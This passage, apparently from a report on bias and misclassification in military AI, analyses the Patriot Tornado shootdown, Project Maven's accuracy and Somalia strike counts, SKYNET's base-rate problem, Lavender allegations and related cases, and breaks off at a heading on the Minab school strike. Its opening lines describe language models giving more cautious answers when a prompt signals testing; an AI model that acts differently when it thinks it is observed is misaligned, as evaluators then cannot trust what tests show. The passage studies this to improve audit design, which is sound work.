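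Chupilkin found that one sentence about testing can lower the average willingness to start a war by 13 points. A model that gives cautious answers in an obvious test may therefore give different ones in deployment. To avoid this, a test has to resemble ordinary use closely enough.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a general audit for anti-Muslim bias, tests models by changing only the religious identity in a prompt. It also adds news articles that the model must take into account and includes tasks in which the model makes decisions as an agent. It presents identical content in several Arabic dialects to separate bias that depends on the language from bias that appears in any language. Armed forces could adapt this design to their own software by changing only the name, dialect or home district in a file, then following the file through every check to the operator's decision.

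## Field tests and strike records of military detection systems

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which traced the wrong classification through every check to the operator's decision.

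### A Tornado classified as a missile

The Patriot's computer compared each object on its radar with a list of criteria, including its flight profile and whether it answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. The criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria when the aircraft began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The aircraft also failed to answer the query, because its transponder had a fault that the crew did not know about. The board suspected a power failure, which did not always trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could query aircraft in more than one mode, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

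The battery's crew then had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. They also had a poor view of the surrounding airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot's criteria were written by people rather than learned from training data, so a system can fail in a new context without machine learning. Under UNIDIR's test, whether this was context transfer depends on how the criteria were meant to be used. If they were meant to work unchanged in any war, they failed within their intended context and the fault was in the design. If they were a default for each force to narrow, using them unchanged over Kuwait was context transfer. The board leaned towards the second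 view, since it thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The human check failed because the crew's training, like the computer's criteria, covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. People trained on the same assumptions that are built into a machine are unlikely to catch the errors those assumptions cause.

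The missing reply to the query was used as a proxy for hostility, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder fails to reply just as an enemy missile does. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found no negligence. The British board concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement, but it listed the transponder alongside the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing codes and several other factors, without ranking them. The broad criteria were therefore one of several causes, and nobody has measured how much they contributed.

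### A model that was confident from the wrong angle

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by the news site Defense One in December 2021, described a test of an experimental American target-recognition program, citing Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program performed well with data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. With data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time.

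Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, and he blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His remark could mean that the average confidence score was 0.9 or that the program reported high confidence in nine cases out of ten, but it was badly miscalibrated either way.

On the first reading, an operator would expect 90 correct answers in every 100 and get 25. The scores implied odds of 9 to 1 that an answer was right, when the real odds were 1 to 3, an overstatement by a factor of 27. Raising the threshold would help little if the wrong answers also scored highly. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate would not be valid either, because the missiles looked different from the new angle. With labelled images from overhead, developers could rescale the scores so that 0.9 became 0.25. The operator would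 then know that the program was unreliable, but its answers would still be wrong three times out of four.

The test is consistent with laboratory results on changes of viewpoint but much less informative. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the angle may explain only part of the drop in performance. Simpson gave no sample size and no exact score for the familiar conditions. He also did not say how many of the errors were false positives, which would put bystanders at direct risk.

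Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians are, according to Defense One, which makes the usual remedy of collecting more images difficult. Developers of radar classifiers face the same shortage of images, so they simulate them.

### What Maven detects and what it combines

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because American forces were recording more than their analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, describes five people who stared at one screen all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Maven's first product was computer vision software that marks objects such as people and vehicles in an image.

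The Maven Smart System came later and does much more. It is a digital map, built by Palantir, that combines information from many sources. Manson cites a public figure of 179 data feeds, including satellite and drone images, radar and intercepted communications. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, also lists location data from mobile devices and social media posts. Vision models mark equipment such as tanks and aircraft and highlight changes in its location. The map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The blue outlines depend on records, and an outdated record can leave a school unprotected, as investigators suspect happened in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

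Manson reports that language models speed up the steps between a detection and a decision, rather than finding targets in images. According to Klare, commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, it can produce a new list from the damage reports. A mistake in a list could therefore come from a vision model, a database record or a language model, and the person reading the list may not be able to tell which.

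When a vision model only marks objects as "person" or "vehicle", the judgement that someone is a fighter comes from an analyst, another data source or the circumstances in which the object appears. Even a perfect vehicle detector could therefore contribute to an attack on a civilian car, and the attack would not lower its accuracy score.

### How accurate is Maven?

Maven's team deployed its software in Somalia by the end of 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that the special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found it sometimes useful. In one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Still, more than half of its detections were wrong.

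Manson's book also gives figures for the first generation of models in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports these figures from an article in The Intercept. The table lists them alongside the test results that Bloomberg published in 2024 from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army rapid-deployment formation.

| Setting | Reported result | What the number seems to measure |
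|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Precision below 50% |
| First models in new terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | "Detection accuracy", without a definition |
| 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | Maven about 60%, human analysts 84% | Share of objects correctly identified |

The rows of the table measure different things, so they can't be read as a steady improvement. Precision, unlike the share of targets found, depends on the base rate. In the 2024 figures, Maven failed on about 40 of every 100 objects and analysts on 16. These figures don't include how many civilian vehicles Maven wrongly marked. A system that finds 60 of 100 tanks could also flag anywhere from a few lorries to hundreds.

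The Bloomberg figures are out of date, since both the models and their data have changed, but the reported cause still matters. Maven's training data consisted mostly of desert scenes, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. Under UNIDIR's test, such data is a problem for an army that expects to fight in forests or snow, because those places are part of the intended use.

To track Maven's accuracy, the 18th Airborne Corps tested the software every 90 days against a baseline from 2020. Brigadier General John Cogbill said in August 2024 that the results got better each time, but he still gave the system a "C" (AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*). The starting point was easy, since in the first exercise of the series soldiers and marines used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at a base in North Carolina (Army Times' *This system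 may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*).

In the check Cogbill describes, the software labels an object as a tank, and an analyst confirms it while a colleague watches. This can catch false positives, but not tanks the software missed. The analyst also sees the software's label before making a judgment, so automation bias could inflate their agreement. If the corps uses these confirmations to retrain the software, the analyst's mistakes become training labels. A stricter test would have analysts label the images before seeing Maven's output.

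Newer figures are mostly about speed. Kraus reports that the corps passed Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day with Maven's help. Manson mentions 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, and Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the version in use in 2026. At that volume, even a 1 per cent misclassification rate would mean about 130 wrong sites, whether the error came from Maven, an old record or a person. One officer described to Manson approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid sequence: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is a single anecdote, but it fits the passive approval that Blanchard and Bruun warn about.

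Moving the models onto drones has been difficult too. Developers took Maven algorithms used to find objects such as tanks in satellite images and adapted them to recognise Chinese warships from a drone. They supplied a huge amount of data from the region, and the models sometimes recognised a destroyer, but Manson concludes that target recognition on these drones has not been successful. Context transfer is only part of the explanation, because Manson also blames late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone.

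Some American planners would accept a higher error rate at sea than in a city. They argue that once a war has started and commercial ships have had time to leave, almost everything in a given area will be hostile. Such a high base rate would give even a mediocre detector high precision. But this holds only if the civilian ships have left, and a detector that registers only the presence of an object cannot confirm that.

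### Retraining in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Americans used Maven there, though Manson recalls that its models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. They gathered more satellite images, asked companies including Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight, using the long columns of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as examples. Kraus writes that by May the corps was frequently giving the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid calling them "targets".

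The episode is good evidence that an army can quickly repair a failure of context transfer if it has fresh examples and engineers on call. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked well, because the public accounts give the number of points passed on but not the share that were correct. The conditions also favoured retraining. Labels were easy to obtain because nobody doubted what the vehicles on the road to Kyiv were, whereas a person hiding in bushes in Somalia cannot be labelled with the same certainty.

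An enemy can also adapt to the model. Images of a tank column on a winter road include few tanks hidden under nets or summer trees, so a model trained on them may lose accuracy as crews learn to hide. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told a reporter in March 2026 that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged" (Air Force Times). Developers can respond to this drift by retraining the model again, but they first need images of the hidden vehicles, which their sensors are most likely to miss.

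Retraining a model on tanks would do little to protect bystanders, because the model can get better at finding Russian armour without getting better at noticing a civilian beside it. The reported successes in Ukraine concern only finding armour.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is the broadest attempt to connect Maven with civilian harm. The Intercept, a news organisation, and Airwars, a British group that records reported civilian deaths, published the joint analysis in November 2026. It uses records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived, in December 2017, with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows of the table give Bot Mutiny's counts, and the third row is calculated from them.

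| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other deaths, about 19, reflect a higher average per strike.

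Even the increase in harm per strike, from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), could be chance. If the true risk had not changed, a difference of that size would turn up roughly one time in four. That calculation treats each strike as independent, but strikes often come in clusters during a single operation, so the probability of a chance difference this large is probably higher.

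Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support this conclusion, since harm did not fall. They do not show that Maven increased harm, although the headline can be read that way. Shabibi names other causes and concedes that a firm answer is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

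The main rival explanation is that the rules for strikes changed. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those standards and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. In a March 2019 report covered by The Intercept (2019), Amnesty International blamed the looser rules for fatal misidentifications. That report appeared years before Maven's role in Somalia became public.

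The timing supports Amnesty's explanation for the number of strikes. Its researchers counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The steepest increase therefore came before Maven arrived. Space Daily reports that 34 of the strikes in 2017 followed the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined.

However, the same dates make the looser rules a weaker explanation for the rise in harm per strike. By Amnesty's count, about two-thirds of the strikes in the "before" period also took place under those rules. If the rules alone determined how many civilians each strike killed, the two periods should differ less than strikes under the old rules differ from strikes under the new ones. Commanders may have needed time to use their new freedom, and local reporting of deaths may have improved. It would be better to compare the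 strikes between April and November 2017 with those after Maven's arrival, since both groups fall under the looser rules, but that comparison would include even fewer strikes.

Maven's early failures in Somalia also make it harder to attribute the deaths to it, because the software could not have influenced strikes while operators had it disconnected. The Airwars version of *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) adds that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Their poor performance there is therefore hard to blame on an unfamiliar country, and the models may have been weak everywhere.

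Maven could also have contributed to the deaths without being biased. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster. If it had done so with the same error rate per strike as human analysts, both strikes and civilian deaths would have increased. A count of deaths cannot distinguish this effect from that of a detector that misclassifies certain people or places, and the Airwars totals do not compare groups.

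The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but did not address the counts. US Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings in 2019. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as late as February 2020, the command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. Airwars counts at least 104 deaths for the four years in its comparison. If the official count were right, there would be almost no civilian harm to attribute to Maven, but the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

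An official inquiry into the El Buur strike found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center (2023)). Files from such inquiries could show whether software had marked the target, if they recorded it. Researchers will have less evidence in future. Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, a record, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp (2026), *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

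### The Barisha strike

Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Manson's book revealed the software's role only in 2026.

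One of the three men in the vehicle, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed the other two, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

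If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, the commander wrongly treated it as hostile, and civilians died. It is unclear from the public account whether the commander did so because of the vehicle's position and direction, the pressure of the raid or some trust in the software. Taking "vehicle detected" to mean "threat detected" would be interpretation bias, but no published evidence establishes that this happened. If the military is right to reject the claim, there may have been no classification error.

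A less sensitive detector might have missed the men, and they might have been spared. Better detection can put more civilians at risk when the next step, deciding who is in the vehicle, does not also improve. An analyst might save civilians by using the same detector to look for bystanders before a strike.

Maven played no part in the 2021 American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus recounts that one member of the Maven team argued the ten would have lived if resistance at Google, the project's first technology partner, had not delayed AI on drone cameras. Another member recalled a friendly-fire incident from 2011 and insisted that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Tornado case directly contradicts the second claim, and Maven scored below human analysts in the 2024 figures. The claim about Kabul can't be tested, because nobody knows what the software would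 have marked there or what the operators would have done about it.

To find out whether bias in Maven changes who dies, an investigator would need to know which strikes relied on it, what it marked before each strike, and who or what was actually there. They would also need the cases in which Maven marked something and nobody fired, because they couldn't learn from strikes alone about the errors that a person caught. Shabibi notes that even the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

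## Reports on systems that score people as suspected militants

Maven detected a vehicle near Barisha but did not identify who was inside, and a camera rarely shows whether someone without a uniform belongs to an armed group. Intelligence agencies have therefore tried to infer membership with software that scores people by how closely their records of calls, contacts and movements resemble those of known militants.

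### Ranking a population from a few known cases

Developers first describe each person or phone with a row of numbers called features. These might include how many places the phone visits in a week, how often its owner changes SIM cards and how many contacts the owner shares with a known militant. Analysts label the few confirmed cases as positive. Nobody has confirmed that everyone else is a civilian, so the developers usually label everyone in a random sample of the population as negative. An algorithm learns which combinations of features separate the two sets, then scores and ranks everybody. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a suspect.

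Labelling everyone in the random sample a non-militant does little harm when militants are rare. The small number of known militants in the training data is a bigger problem. A handful of couriers may have similar habits because of their work, because they live in the same region, or because analysts found them all in the same way. The software can't separate these causes, so it gives higher scores to people who resemble the militants an agency already knows about.

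The definition of the label matters even more. "Militant" could mean a member of an armed wing, an employee of a government that the armed group runs, or anyone who helps the group. A civil-defence worker, who does rescue and firefighting, is not a militant under the first definition but may be one under the others. If developers label such workers as militants, the algorithm learns to treat their pattern of calls as incriminating and raises the scores of other people who make similar calls, perhaps ambulance drivers. Testing won't reveal this if the testers use the same definition, because they will count each flagged rescue worker as a correct result.

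### SKYNET and the 55 million phones

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked slides from June 2012 that describe an early test. The analysts had records for about 55 million phones but only seven known courier entries, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. Since one person can use several SIM cards, the seven entries may represent fewer than seven people.

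The analysts described each phone by 80 features. A second presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists behaviour they looked for, including only receiving calls, frequently changing SIM card or handset, frequently powering down, and sharing travel patterns. In the test, they removed one courier entry at a time, trained the software on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had removed.

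The analysts' first method compared each phone with the average courier. When set to find half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones. A random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision rules, reduced this false-positive rate to 0.18 per cent. They then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", using only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent. The next table applies the last two rates to all 55 million phones. Its numbers of courier phones are invented because nobody has published a real figure.

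| False-positive rate | Ordinary phones flagged | Precision with 100 courier phones | Precision with 1,000 courier phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

Both versions would still miss half the couriers. Even at the lower rate, there would have to be about 8,800 courier phones in Pakistan for half the flagged phones to belong to couriers. This is the same base-rate problem as in the road and truck calculations, with a much larger population.

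Both error rates are uncertain. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, so given chance variation in the sample, the true national total of wrongly flagged phones could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The software missed four of seven couriers, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. The slides describe holding back couriers for testing, but they don't describe doing the same with ordinary phones. If the software was trained on the ordinary phones it was tested on, its real false-positive rate would be higher.

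The extra training examples also made the training circular. Analysts selected them partly for their travel patterns, then trained software to find couriers by those same patterns. A courier who rarely travelled was unlikely to enter the data.

Among phones that had visited both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that he has "absolutely" denied this. A reporter who interviews militants may travel to the same places as a courier, and phone records do not show why someone made the trip. The slide also gives Zaidan a number in TIDE, an American database of terrorism suspects, so the accusation may have come from an older record rather than the score.

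The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, when a random draw would have included fewer than one. The score was clearly better than chance at finding phones the agency was already monitoring. But being under surveillance does not confirm that somebody is a courier, and the other 479 phones lacked even that evidence.

It is unknown whether SKYNET's scores ever led to a strike. The slides call the findings preliminary and present the test as a search for leads. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a commentary that quotes a former NSA director as saying "we kill people based on metadata." The remark supports the view that phone records contributed to killings, but it does not connect any death to SKYNET. The figures of 99,000 and 4,400 estimate how many phones would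 be flagged at such error rates, not how many people were attacked.

### Lavender as Israeli officers described it

The most detailed allegations about a scoring system in war concern Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI targeting. They said that Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

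A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" similar to Lavender but does not name the system. The book suggests raising a person's rating for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. An officer who had used Lavender told the Associated Press (AP) in 2025 that its ranking drew on intercepted calls and family ties, such as having a father who was a known militant. If Lavender used changes of phone and address, the war would have made both less informative, because bombing forced civilians to move and to borrow or replace phones.

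One source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers in the training data. The source said this made the software more likely to select civilians with similar communication patterns. Other sources said Lavender had flagged police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

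The number of suspects depended on the threshold. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lowering the threshold lengthens the list and usually reduces precision. Suppose a high threshold lists 20,000 people, of whom 90 per cent are militants. If a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants, precision across the whole list falls to 76 per cent and the number of people wrongly listed rises from 2,000 to 8,800.

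About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate may also have changed with the threshold.

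The 10 per cent is also hard to interpret because the article defines it in two ways. It first describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", then says the remaining 10 per cent were not members of the military wing. If the staff checked only affiliation, a rescue worker on the Hamas government's payroll could have counted as a correct result. The error rate for identifying fighters would then have been higher than 10 per cent, by an unknown amount. The check also covered only people Lavender had selected, so it could not show how many militants the system missed.

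B. said that officers spent about 20 seconds checking each suspected junior militant, and that they only confirmed the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. They assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake because the armed wings had no female members. The check could not detect what B. called the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

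Some of the officers defended the method. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept some errors. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A scoring system could in principle be more consistent than angry people, but it could also misclassify the same civilian every time.

The alleged errors also endangered people whom Lavender had not selected. The sources said that officers attacked targets in their family homes and, for part of the war, were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Separate software estimated how many civilians were in a house, but its counts were inaccurate, according to the investigation. The residents it missed would have been in danger even if Lavender had identified the militant correctly.

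### The Israeli military's account

In a statement that appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It also denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

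A longer article by the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, sets out the official procedure. A trained analyst must identify each target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice. The rules require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every attack and forbid strikes on whole categories of people. The IDF says that Lavender's data are regularly updated and verified, and that appearing in the database is not enough on its own for someone to be identified as a target. It also maintains that such tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, but gives no error rate.

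The claim that the IDF does not use predictive software is difficult to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by one of its officers, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. However, the system he described was first used in 2021, whereas +972's sources said that the army developed Lavender for the later war. The lecture is therefore good evidence that the army had this kind of system, but weaker evidence that Lavender was one.

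The dispute over human review is harder to resolve, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers under pressure ignored the rules. Having several levels of approval may also provide less scrutiny than it appears to. Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel's Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (2025), which summarises reporting by The Washington Post, says that senior commanders did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

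The six officers' accounts agree on much of the process but not on its timing. One said mass attacks on junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others dated the approval for automatic use to about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the attacks were ending when the approval came. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

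### Which kind of bias was it?

If the allegations are true, several kinds of bias were at work.

| Alleged failure | Source of bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-defence workers among the training examples of operatives | Training data | The label covers people outside the military wing |
| Relatives, police and rescue workers flagged for their contacts | Focus | Contact and kinship stand in for fighting |
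| People flagged for a shared name or second-hand phone | Processing | The method assumes that a name or number identifies one person |
| An auxiliary tool becomes a near-automatic source of targets | Context transfer | The task has changed |
| Officers assume 90 per cent accuracy after lowering the threshold | Interpretation | The figure describes an earlier list |

Whether the first row shows bias depends on the standard used. If commanders deliberately counted civil-defence workers as Hamas operatives, the software applied their definition correctly. Its output was still biased when measured against the narrower standard of membership in the military wing, but better engineering would not have fixed that. Whether the law permits such a label, or the use of contacts as a proxy indicator, is a separate question.

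Drift also occurred because phones changed hands during the war, making the link between a number and its owner less reliable over time. The 20-second check resembles automation bias, but the sources describe something closer to an instruction not to investigate. If superiors did give that instruction, training officers to be more sceptical would do little.

### Mistranslated calls and a list of students

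*Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), part of an AP investigation, reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products rose to nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. An intelligence officer said the army used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems.

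The fuller Associated Press account describes two errors. In one, a machine mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a grenade launcher's tube. The mistake, which the person checking the translation missed at first, could have put people discussing payments on target lists. In the other, the system treated high-school students in Gaza as potential militants. The only incriminating item in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", an exam list with at least 1,000 names.

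The officer who described these errors said he had caught both, the first only because he happened to be there. His account shows that a person can stop a bad classification, but also that the regular check failed at least once. The IDF says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target, but one intelligence officer told AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect translations. According to Misbar's summary, Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists before the war as it hired more engineers, which would have left fewer people able to notice such errors.

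AP does not connect either error to a particular Microsoft or OpenAI model, and Israel also has its own translation software. It notes that OpenAI's speech model, Whisper, can produce text that nobody spoke, but the records AP reviewed did not show which OpenAI models the army used. The evidence against commercial models is therefore weaker than the evidence against unchecked machine translation in general. In both examples, the wrong content entered a person's file before any score or recommendation.

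AP also investigated an Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed three girls, Rimas, Taline and Liane, and their grandmother as they fled by car. An Israeli intelligence officer thought that AI had probably identified a residence and that the error could have been a faulty record or a strike on the wrong vehicle. A second source confirmed that the attack was a mistake. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. AP had witnesses, video and two inside sources but could not determine what role the software played.

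### A language model trained on intercepted Arabic

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted Palestinian conversations. An officer who led the project had said in a public lecture that existing models handled formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the magazine could not establish whether the model had entered service.

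Training on everyday speech would fill a gap in the data and could prevent some translation errors, but it would not make the model better at judging who is dangerous. Sources said the army already used smaller models to find Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking" and to predict who might throw stones. "Troublemaking" is an even vaguer label than "operative", and a model that understands the dialect perfectly could still apply it to someone who is merely angry about the occupation.

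Several sources considered accuracy less important than the number of arrests these tools made possible. One said a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. With a fixed quota, a better model would change who is arrested but not how many. The IDF did not answer detailed questions about the project but said it uses technology through "a rigorous process led by professionals".

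### Facial recognition in Gaza

Facial recognition can match a face to one on a list, but it can't determine whether the person on the list belongs there. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reports that the army used software from Corsight, an Israeli company, to identify people in crowds and grainy drone footage. The army also uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos and used its search function to find matches. Google Photos is a consumer service for organising personal pictures, so using it to pick out suspects in a war is a clear case of context transfer.

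According to the newspaper, the technology led to the mistaken arrest of the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers allegedly beat and interrogated. The short account leaves unclear whether the software confused his face with another person's or matched it correctly to a wrong entry. A sharper camera might prevent a false match but would not fix a wrong entry.

### Leaked figures on deaths and detentions

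In 2025, +972 Magazine published figures from classified Israeli databases. One database suggested that at least 83 per cent of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. This figure can't be used as Lavender's error rate because it includes bystanders and people killed in attacks unrelated to the system. Another database indicated that only one in four of about 6,000 detainees from Gaza were militants. That is closer to a measure of precision, but it covers everyone detained, whether software, an informant or a soldier had picked them out.

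The magazine also reported in June 2025 that the army bombed neighbourhoods after declaring them empty using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate. Such an algorithm could lead to civilian deaths without scoring anyone as a militant, if it failed to detect people who were still at home. The leaked death figures cannot be used to distinguish any civilians killed this way from people whom Lavender wrongly selected.

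Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that outsiders can rarely establish what part AI played in a particular use of force. The published evidence on Lavender contains no error rates by group. Lavender reportedly scored only people in Gaza, so comparing error rates by nationality would reveal little. The ordinary calls and movements of rescue workers, militants' relatives and displaced families most resemble the behaviour that the software reportedly learned to treat as suspicious, so it would be more informative to compare error rates for these groups with those for other civilians.

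## The Minab school strike and out-of-date target records

Buildings can change use, and a target database stays accurate only if somebody records the change. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and it still had a military label in the American target data.

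### From naval building to school

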